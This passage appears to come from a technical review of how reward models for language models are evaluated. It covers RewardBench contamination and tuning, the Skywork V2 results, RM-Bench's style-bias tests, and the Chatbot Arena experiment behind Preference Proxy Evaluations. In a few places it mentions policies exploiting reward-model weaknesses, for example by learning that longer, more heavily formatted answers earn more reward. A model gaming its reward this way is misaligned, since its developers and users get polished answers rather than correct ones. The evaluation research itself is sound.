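The RewardBench team then found that some of Skywork's training prompts matched prompts in the benchmark. Lambert published the counts in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script flagged a RewardBench prompt if it shared a run of at least seven words with a training prompt. Grouped by section, the matches are:

| Section | Pairs | Matches | Share |
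|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning, math | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Reasoning, code | 984 | 297 | 30% |
| All | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

The real overlap was probably smaller. The script searched six training sources separately, so it could count one prompt several times. The code matches are mostly the same 50 or so problems in six programming languages, and a seven-word match in a math question can be just a stock phrase. Some matches were clearly copies, though, including a long request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. The script compared only prompts, so a match doesn't mean that RewardBench's answers were in the training data.

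The overlap seems to have been unintentional. Nearly all the flagged training pairs came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had written. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the overlapping prompts and that the model was repeating them. RewardBench had also reused prompts already in popular training sets such as Alpaca.

Skywork removed about 5,000 pairs from Magpie Ultra and released retrained models as version 0.2. The 27B model's overall score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, and the 8B model's rose from 92.5 to 93.1. On Reasoning, which had 79% of the matches, the 27B model rose from 96.1% to 98.1%. The overall gains are only about one standard error, so they may be due to chance, but the scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them.

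The cleaning left 460 matches in the other training sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also removed every matched pair, and the results barely changed. They found even more matches, 800, in Preference 700K, the mixture that had given the Gemma model its much lower score. Prompt overlap is therefore a poor explanation for Skywork's lead.

Further filtering raised the 27B model's score to 96.8, but Skywork-Reward's developers did not release that version. They wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

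### The developers' own retest

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. The scores were positively related overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, the other scores sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed.

The paper's full results show this. The last column below averages five scores: two from Preference Proxy Evaluations (one based on human votes and one on checkable answers) and one each from RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, math and coding pairs. The average leaves out RewardBench 2, which follows the original RewardBench more closely.

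| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of five newer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 64.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 65.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 65.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 56.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 68.9 |

The 27B Skywork model beat Starling by 13.5 points on RewardBench but by only 1.2 points on the newer tests. FsfairX trailed the 8B Skywork model by 8.4 points on RewardBench but beat it by 1.2 points on the newer tests. Across the 24 ordinary reward models with full results, excluding V2, the correlation between RewardBench scores and scores on the newer tests is 0.31. It rises to 0.57 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which did worst on the newer tests. A very low RewardBench score is still a warning, but a gap of several points between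 two good models does little to predict how they will do on other tests.

The highest-ranked models on the leaderboard were also more alike than they seemed. Of the top 20, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Several teams had modified the loss function of the 27B Gemma model, but none of their versions had a higher average score across the seven benchmarks than Skywork's own v0.2.

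Skywork was promoting a replacement, so it had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of existing models. But its comparison includes its own earlier models, and the results agree with those of the Yonsei and Nvidia teams, who had no such reason.

### More data and human checks in V2

For V2, the Skywork team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked pairs by hand, using search engines and AI models. Language models labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model, looked for new pairs resembling the ones it got wrong, and labelled those next. Eight rounds of this produced about 1 million pairs.

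In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining pairs without human help. This left 26 million pairs. The team used them to train seven reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An eighth, experimental model was also trained on the 14 million discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

Human filtering seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced almost no gain. With the full method, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8B model to outscore INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model.

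V2 improved much less on RewardBench than on the five newer scores. The 8B Llama version scored 96.4 on RewardBench, 3.3 points above its v0.2 predecessor, while its average on the newer scores rose by 20 points, from 63.8 to 84.0. A developer relying on RewardBench would also have chosen the old 27B model over the smallest V2 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 85.2 on RewardBench, 9 points lower, but its average on the newer scores was 4 points higher.

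V2 also did well on best-of-N tests. On the best-of-N part of RMB, the 8B Llama version averaged 82.5%, compared with 61.5% for the old 27B model and 66.1% for GPT-4o. On the five sets of checkable problems in Preference Proxy Evaluations, accuracy kept rising with N for every V2 model except the 1.7B version on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning with old and new reward models. The last two columns give the policies' average scores on four chat benchmarks.

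| Reward model used | RewardBench | Newer average | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B v0.2 | 93.1 | 63.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 75.2 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork Gemma-2-27B v0.2 | 94.3 | 65.8 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.0 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The newer average ranks the four reward models in the same order as the policies trained with them, for both sets of policies. RewardBench ranks the old 27B model above V2-Qwen3-4B, even though V2-Qwen3-4B produced better policies. The Llama policy trained with the old 8B model as its reward scored below the version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The comparison covers four reward models, has no error bars, and uses prompts from Skywork's own data, so small differences may not hold up.

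### An outside test of V2

Zhilin Wang, who had led work on a competing reward model at Nvidia, was suspicious of V2's large gains on every benchmark. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Wang pointed out that Skywork had not released the new data, so nobody could check it for benchmark items. Wang looked for an indirect test instead.

In the knowledge part of JudgeBench, each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times in a row, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. The answers still contained the letter once, so a reward model judging the content should have done about as well as before.

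The experimental 40-million-pair model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points. The two 2024 models fell by about as much as the standard V2 models, so the edit probably accounts for around 5 points of the drop. The other 8 or 9 points suggest that the experimental model had learned something about JudgeBench's format. But the test used only 154 pairs, and Wang did not consider it conclusive. The test gives no particular reason to distrust the standard 8B version, which fell from 74.7% to 70.1%.

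Skywork had removed any training pair that shared 13 words in a row with a benchmark prompt. A later search also covered the answers and looked for matches as short as five words. It found no further contamination, but Wang noted that such searches can miss reworded questions and multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

### How style can outweigh a mistake

RM-Bench shows one weakness behind the 2024 models' high scores. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), who were not part of the Skywork team, built its 1,327 test items on chat, safety, math and code. In most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer, so a reward model can't pick the correct one just by preferring the stronger writer. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a good answer. For math and code, they sampled answers until they had one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

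Each item has a correct and a wrong answer, both written in short, detailed and formatted versions. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per item. Three are "normal" comparisons, where both answers have the same style. Three are "easy" ones, where the correct answer is longer or more formatted, and three are "hard" ones, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted.

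In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

The table includes results from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, and from an experiment with Skywork's data in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

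| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Skywork v0.2 data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, same data reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

If style had no effect, the three columns would be about equal. Instead, the 27B Skywork model preferred the wrong answer in 58% of the hard comparisons. If the gap between the two answers' scores follows a bell curve, an accuracy of 71.9% means that being correct shifts the gap by about 0.6 standard deviations. The easy and hard results imply that the fancier style shifts it by about 0.7. By this estimate, style counted for slightly more than correctness, though the calculation is rough because it pools four kinds of task.

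ArmoRM spotted mistakes equally well when the styles matched and was much less sensitive to style, yet RewardBench scored it about 4 points lower. The 8B v0.2 model has a stranger pattern, with 70.5% on easy pairs, 74.2% on normal and 49.3% on hard, so a simple preference for long, formatted answers doesn't explain its results.

The training data appears to be the main source of the 27B model's bias. The 9B Gemma model that Wang and colleagues trained on Skywork's v0.2 pairs has almost the same three scores as the 27B model. They then weighted each pair by its estimated effect on RM-Bench results and trained again. Accuracy rose by 14 points on hard pairs, fell by 14 on easy ones, and barely changed on normal ones. Reweighting reduced the preference for style but didn't make the model better at finding mistakes. Since they used RM-Bench to choose the weights, the result is better evidence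 of where the bias comes from than of how well the new model would work in practice.

How much this bias matters depends on how the reward model is used. For best-of-N sampling, where the answers share a style, the normal score is more relevant. In reinforcement learning, the policy can change its style and may learn that longer answers with more headings earn more reward.

Liu, Yao and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of policies that other researchers had trained with PPO. The correlation was 0.55, against 0.21 for RewardBench. The comparison covers only four reward models on three kinds of task, and neither correlation is statistically significant, though they called RM-Bench's relation to policy performance strong. They also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code. RM-Bench is more useful for detecting a particular flaw in a reward model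 than for predicting which reward model will train the best policy.

### Rewording RewardBench

Wu and colleagues tested ten top RewardBench models on altered versions of the benchmark's pairs. Their 28 alterations include typos, added quotation marks, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. In one example, changing a few words reversed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2's preference. All ten models lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the more adversarial alterations.

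In the math pairs, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Answer format, like length, is therefore a misleading cue in these pairs.

The detailed paraphrase results are for reward models that Wu and colleagues trained, not for Skywork's. When Llama 3 70B paraphrased the prompts and answers, their standard model lost 5.0 points on Chat, 6.6 on Chat Hard, 11.8 on Safety and 4.9 on Reasoning. Some of this loss may come from the paraphrasing itself, which can blur the difference between two answers. The other alterations caused larger losses in every section except Safety, averaging 21.9 points on Reasoning.

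They then trained a second model with an added penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. This model lost less accuracy under the alterations in all four sections, and policies aligned with it won up to 59% of comparisons against those aligned with the standard model. But it scored 2 to 6 points lower on the original RewardBench, so a team choosing by leaderboard score would have rejected it.

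### Contamination, tuning or a narrow benchmark

A high benchmark score can fail to carry over to other tests for several reasons. Test items may have leaked into the training data. Developers may have chosen their data and methods by how much they raised the score, without training on any test items. Or the benchmark may cover too little, so even an honestly built model can score well despite serious flaws.

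Contamination is poorly supported as the main cause for the 2024 Skywork models, because their scores rose when the overlapping prompts were removed. The evidence for tuning to RewardBench is stronger. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared eight loss functions by RewardBench score, and much of their data carried labels from the previous leader. They suggested that the removed pairs might have expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, which would explain the rise. None of this is improper, but repeatedly selecting by one test tends to favor the preferences built into it.

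Such tuning is a problem because RewardBench is narrow. It would do no harm if the benchmark covered everything a developer cared about. The 27B model scored 89.9% on Chat Hard, which its makers could reasonably take as evidence that polished wrong answers did not fool it. RM-Bench then found that such answers often fooled it.

Fresh, private test items protect against leaks, but if they have the same design as the public ones, they will miss the same flaws. If the benchmark is narrow, the developer needs a different kind of test, preferably one that uses answers from their own policy.

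Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much contamination affects rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public language models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect leaks, since one model deliberately trained on GSM8K test questions fell 17 places. They explain the stable rankings by suggesting that most models have seen public tests to a similar degree, so all the scores rise together.

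In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues found a much less even pattern of leakage in four newer base models (models that have not yet had chat training). They let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question and checked whether it reproduced other questions from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems with their reference solutions and 80% of GSM8K with the answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and under 1%. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

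That adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, so ERNIE's true position is uncertain. But the two studies are compatible, because contamination can change rankings only when it affects some models much more than others. Xiao and Cheng studied models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so their reassuring result may not hold for current ones.

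Neither study tested reward models. On RewardBench in 2024, the overlap was fairly widespread, since Preference 700K had more matches than Skywork's data and was a common training set. By Xiao and Cheng's reasoning, such widespread overlap would have had a limited effect on the ranking. The newer leaks could be a bigger problem, because most reward models start from language models and RewardBench's code pairs all come from a version of HumanEval. A reward model built on a language model that has memorized the reference solutions could pick the working program without being able to judge code.

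## Preference Proxy Evaluations, nine reward models judged by human votes

Most of the evidence so far compares one automatic test with another or counts correct answers to math problems. But a chatbot developer wants to know whether people will prefer the chatbot's answers after it is trained with a particular reward model. In 2024, Frick and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained nine versions of one language model, each with a different reward model, and asked the public to vote on their answers. They used the votes to check a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

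### One language model trained nine ways

The team chose nine general-purpose reward models that were popular and did well on RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. The policy, Meta's small chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 were real user requests, 500 came from MMLU-Pro (a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and 500 came from the MATH training set.

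Each reward model then scored the same 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the team used the model's top-scoring answer as the chosen one. To pick the rejected answer, they drew a rank at random and took the answer the model had placed at that rank, using the same random ranks for all nine models. The nine training sets therefore differed only in how the reward models had ranked the answers. The team then trained a policy on each set, using DPO with identical settings.

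The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, read answers from two models and pick the better one before seeing the models' names. For six days in September 2024, the nine policies competed there against one another and three unmodified Llama models. About 6,120 users cast 12,190 votes, or roughly 2,000 per model.

Arena scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to

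1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table adds each reward model's RewardBench score from around that time. Skywork published the leaderboard's top seven for September 2024, which includes five of the nine models. The InternLM2-7B score is from InternLM, and the OffsetBias score is from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

| Reward model used for training | Difference from starting model | Arena score | 95% interval | RewardBench |
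|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (Llama 3.1 70B, unmodified)* | +50 | 1228 | 1218–1238 | – |
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 | 1216 | 1206–1226 | – |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 | 1209 | 1199–1219 | – |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 89.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | +11 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 90.8 |
| *None (Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model)* | 0 | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
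| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 92.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 93.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 90.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 92.2 |
| *None (Llama 3 8B, unmodified)* | −26 | 1152 | 1143–1162 | – |

Training with Athene-RM-70B raised the policy's score by 38 points, which means the trained policy should beat the starting model in about 55% of votes. The gain closed three-quarters of the gap between the starting model and one almost nine times as large.

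Many of the intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. Athene-RM-70B's interval overlaps those of the next three, and ArmoRM's overlaps that of the starting model. The bottom four policies are 2 to 6 points below the starting model, but their intervals largely overlap with its own. Voters noticed no improvement in these four, but there is no good evidence that training made them worse. The top four are clearly better than the bottom four, because no interval in one group overlaps any in the other.

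### The leaderboard pointed the wrong way

The reward models that ranked first, third and fourth on RewardBench in September 2024 all produced policies that scored slightly below the starting point. The two reward models with the lowest RewardBench scores in the table produced clear improvements. Neither Athene model was in the leaderboard's top seven. Across the seven reward models with a RewardBench score, the correlation between RewardBench and Arena scores is −0.86. With so few models, the plausible range is wide, about −0.3 to −0.98, but it excludes zero.

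Most teams use RewardBench to choose among strong reward models, and it was no help with that here. The result doesn't mean that a low RewardBench score is a good sign, because Frick and colleagues picked their candidates from near the top of the leaderboard, and the seven known scores span only about 7 points. A reward model that scored 60 would probably have trained a poor policy.

A software setting may have lowered one of the results. Skywork's 27B reward model agreed with human votes only 56.6% of the time in PPE's tests, and Skywork warns that a default setting in a common software library can badly degrade this model. Version 0.2, trained on nearly the same data, later reached 63.6% in the results of Liu, Zeng and colleagues, while the 8B model's score barely changed between versions. Frick and colleagues do not mention the setting, so this explanation is only a suspicion. Without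 the 27B model, the correlation is still −0.85.

Style does not explain the result either. People on Chatbot Arena tend to like long, heavily formatted answers, so the team recalculated the scores with a statistical adjustment for both. Athene-RM-70B's lead over the starting model shrank from 38 to 32 points, but the same five policies stayed above the starting model and the same four stayed below it.

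### The two parts of PPE

Training and testing nine policies is too expensive to repeat for every new reward model. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is meant to be a cheap substitute. It has one part based on human votes and one based on checkable answers.

The first part has 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chat models of 2023 and 2024, with votes from Chatbot Arena. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, and just over half are in English. A reward model's main score is its pairwise accuracy on votes that weren't ties. The team also ranked the 20 chat models by each reward model's preferences and compared this ranking with the one from the votes.

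All methods had low accuracy on this part. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with voters 66.6% of the time, and a panel of language models acting as judges reached 68.6%. Always choosing the longer answer scored 59.8%, higher than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, OffsetBias and the 27B Skywork model. The standard error is about 0.4 points, so a 2-point lead is probably real here, though it would mean little on RewardBench.

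The second part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single policy. The prompts come from five tests that can be checked automatically: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Four policies generated the answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The team usually kept a prompt only if 10% to 90% of its answers were correct, because a lone correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess.

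This design avoids two weaknesses of RewardBench. A policy made the mistakes by itself, and a reward model can't pick the correct answer by recognizing which model wrote it.

To measure pairwise accuracy, the team drew five pairs of answers per prompt, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The pairs also let the team compare reward models with language models acting as judges, which can't easily rank 32 answers at once. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 68% of the time with one published set of instructions and 59% with another, so a judge's benchmark score applies only to the instructions used in the test.

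### Best-of-K curves that rise and fall

The stored answers also support best-of-N tests, which Frick and colleagues call best-of-K. For each K from 1 to 32, they estimated how often the reward model's favorite among K random answers was correct. They summarized each curve by its highest point, by its value at K = 32, and by an error relative to perfect picking:

error = average over K of (correctness of the pick − correctness of the best available answer)²

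Correctness is either 0 or 1, so the squared term is 1 only when the reward model picks a wrong answer even though a correct one is available. The error is therefore pass@K minus best-of-K accuracy, averaged over all 32 values of K.

Every reward model the team tested had a lower average at K = 32 than at its peaks, whereas the curve of a good reward model would keep rising. For answers by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged 56.5% at its peaks and 46.2% at K = 32, while Athene-RM-70B fell only from 63.3% to 60.5%. Many of the declines were on the programming problems, where Gui and colleagues also found failures.

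Reporting only the highest point of a curve can hide this failure. On the programming problems, the rule that prefers longer answers ranked only about a third of correct-wrong pairs correctly, much worse than chance. Its best-of-K score was still 56.8%, just above InternLM2-7B-Reward's 56.2%, probably because its curve peaked at K = 1, where there is only one answer to choose from. In that case, the peak credits the rule with the policy's average score, even though using the rule to choose among more answers lowers that score.

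The team chose K = 32 partly because it believed this shifts a policy about as far as PPO does. That is doubtful, because the KL divergence for K = 32 is only about 2.5, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO usually moves a policy much further.

### Which scores predicted the votes

The next table shows the PPE scores of the nine reward models, ordered by the Arena scores of the policies trained with them. The middle two columns give pairwise accuracy on checkable problems, and the last gives the peak of the best-of-K curve averaged over the five tests.

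| Reward model | Human votes | All five tests | MATH only | Best-of-K peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 79% | 65.0% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 71% | 57.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 73% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 68% | 59.7% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 61% | 71% | 56.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 70% | 56.6% |
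| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 63% | 54.7% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 70% | 59.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 65% | 57.4% |

Frick and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena results best overall, ahead of correctness measures such as best-of-K. They reported a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results. Among the correctness measures, math predicted the votes best.

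Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives similar results, though not an identical order. The right-hand column leaves out the two Athene models.

| Measure | Nine reward models | Without Athene |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, human votes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five tests | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Area under the ROC curve, five tests | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-K peak, five tests | 0.59 | 0.28 |
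| Best-of-K at K = 32, five tests | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| Pairwise accuracy, MATH | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-K peak, MATH | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| RewardBench | – | −0.86 |

In this version, pairwise accuracy on MATH has a slightly higher correlation than accuracy on human votes over all prompts. Accuracy on votes for coding prompts alone is slightly higher still, at 0.79. These gaps are far too small to rank the measures with nine data points. The MATH result is encouraging for teams that can only test on checkable problems, but the same calculation with the published pairwise accuracies on GPQA and IFEval gives correlations of only about 0.15, so using checkable problems doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

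How well a reward model ranked the 20 chat models had almost no relation to the votes. Skywork's 27B model ranked them almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but did worse on individual pairs than the rule that prefers longer answers. Each chat model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so errors on single answers mostly cancel out in the average. They remain in DPO, which trains on single answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing chatbots.

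A reward model's score in its weakest category also predicted the Arena results better than its average score did. The team divided the human votes into six overlapping categories (hard, easy, instruction-following, coding and math prompts, and pairs with similar answers) and put the scores in each on a common scale. For nearly every measure, the correlation with the Arena results rose as they gave more weight to a reward model's worst categories, reaching 0.80 for accuracy.

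Frick and colleagues argue that this happens because a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. That explanation fits PPO better than their own experiment, where the policy generated all its answers before training began and so could not search for weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that a reward model with a weak category mislabels many of the training pairs in that category, and voters notice the resulting bad answers more than small improvements elsewhere. In either case, a developer should look at the lowest category score before the average.

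### Why best-of-N was not the best guide

Ignoring pairwise tests and relying on best-of-N, as the math comparisons in the earlier sections might suggest, could lead a team to choose a reward model that trains a worse policy. InternLM's 20B model beat its 7B model by 59.8% to 57.3% on the best-of-K peak, and it also led on RewardBench. But the policy trained with the 7B model scored 31 points higher on Chatbot Arena, well outside the margin of error. Among the main measures, the 7B model led only in accuracy on human votes and in the math scores, both by small margins.

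One reason is that DPO uses more of the ranking. The chosen answer in this experiment was the top-ranked of 16, so accuracy at the top did matter. But the rejected answer could come from anywhere in the ranking, and best-of-K accuracy doesn't measure whether lower-ranked answers are worse.

The other reason is that most of the voters' requests were not math or science problems with one right answer. People also care about tone, clarity and whether an answer addresses what they asked. A best-of-K test on checkable problems measures the ability to select correct answers, but it doesn't directly measure these other qualities.

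These two reasons are hard to separate, because the comparison between human-vote accuracy and best-of-K changes both the metric and the kind of label. The correctness data allow a fairer comparison, since both metrics use the same problems and answers. Pairwise accuracy still leads there, with 0.66 against 0.59 for the best-of-K peak and 0.45 for K = 32, but nine reward models are too few to establish a difference of this size. The experiment is therefore better evidence for testing on the right kind of request than for pairwise accuracy as a metric. It doesn't support the idea that best-of-N is the better test for every purpose.

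Frick and colleagues make a similar qualification, suggesting that best-of-K scores may be more useful to teams whose training methods carry a higher risk of overoptimization. Best-of-N also remains the most direct test for a team that will use its reward model to pick among answers, because it measures that use.

### Nine models and two from the same team

All the correlations are uncertain because the sample has only nine reward models. At that size, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category with the same nine results. The best combination will look good partly by chance, and the team had no second set of policies to check it on. The same caution applies to the 0.80 for the worst categories.

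The two Athene models add to this problem. The AI company Nexusflow developed them, and the citation on its page *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B* includes Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu, four of PPE's nine authors. This overlap probably did not affect the Arena scores, because the voting was blind. A bigger concern is that people who build both a reward model and a benchmark may apply the same idea of a good answer to both. Nexusflow does not describe the training data on that page. If Athene was trained on votes like those on Chatbot Arena, it would do well on both the benchmark and the final test, and the benchmark would look more predictive than it is for other reward models.

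The right-hand column of the correlation table leaves these two out. Without them, the correlation for human-vote accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven models. Removing the best performers narrows the range of results and would weaken most correlations, so the drop doesn't show that the benchmark fails, but it does mean that PPE's success in this experiment consisted largely of identifying Athene as the best. The negative result for RewardBench doesn't depend on Athene.

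Later papers have sometimes treated the link as more settled than this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues cite the strong correlation as evidence that PPE is a reliable benchmark for real-world use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still includes it among its standard tests. PPE is probably worth including, since its pairs resemble real choices more closely than RewardBench's do. The team also made the human part easy to refresh with new votes in case the data leaked into training sets. But the original validation covers nine reward models from 2024, and the correlation may not hold for models twenty points better.

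The experiment also used only one policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one training method, DPO. Meta had already trained the model on preferences, so it may have been harder to improve than a less polished model. A larger policy might need a reward model that detects subtler mistakes, and the best reward models for PPO might differ from the best ones for DPO. Frick and colleagues acknowledge both limits and ask for tests with other methods.

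The paper also reports only one trained policy for each reward model. The intervals in the Arena table cover randomness in the votes but not in the training, so they don't show how much a policy's score would change if the team repeated the DPO run with a different random seed.

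## Controlled experiments on accuracy and the policy that results

The nine reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment differed in size, base model and training data, so we can't tell from the votes which of these differences led to better policies. Two other studies avoided this problem by using one reward model in place of human judgment, as Gao and colleagues had done, and varying the others in a controlled way.

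Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used controlled experiments to measure how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, which accuracy does not measure.

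### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues made ten versions of a training set of about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels in each so that the worse answer counted as the chosen one. They then trained a reward model on each version, always starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The flips overlapped, so versions with 5% and 15% of their labels flipped, for example, would disagree on 10% of the pairs.

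Each of the ten reward models was used in turn as the true or "golden" reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy and the golden model ranked in the same order. The experiment didn't use RewardBench's own labels, so it tests accuracy as a metric, not the leaderboard's labels.

The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. The team optimized it against each reward model in two ways, with PPO without a KL penalty and with best-of-N at N = 1,280, which took 35 million scores. To measure the outcome, they defined the normalised drop ratio. If J(π) is the average golden score of policy π's answers, then

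normalised drop ratio = (J(π_proxy) − J(π0)) / (J(π_golden) − J(π0))

Here π0 is the starting policy, π_proxy is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π_golden is the policy optimized against the golden model with the same settings. For example, if optimizing against the golden model raises the golden score from 1.0 to 3.0, but optimizing against the proxy raises it only to 2.2, the ratio is 0.6. Despite the name, higher is better. A ratio of 1 means the proxy improved the policy as much as the golden model did, 0 means it brought no improvement, and a negative ratio means it made the policy worse.

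| Relation between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation (ranks only) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation (order of each two proxies) | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average of 1/rank for the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall figures imply that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% of the time with PPO. The last row is closer to a developer's situation. Its average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and 0.31 if one of the nine proxies were chosen at random. Accuracy was clearly useful, but proxies with similar accuracy often had quite different ratios, especially with PPO.

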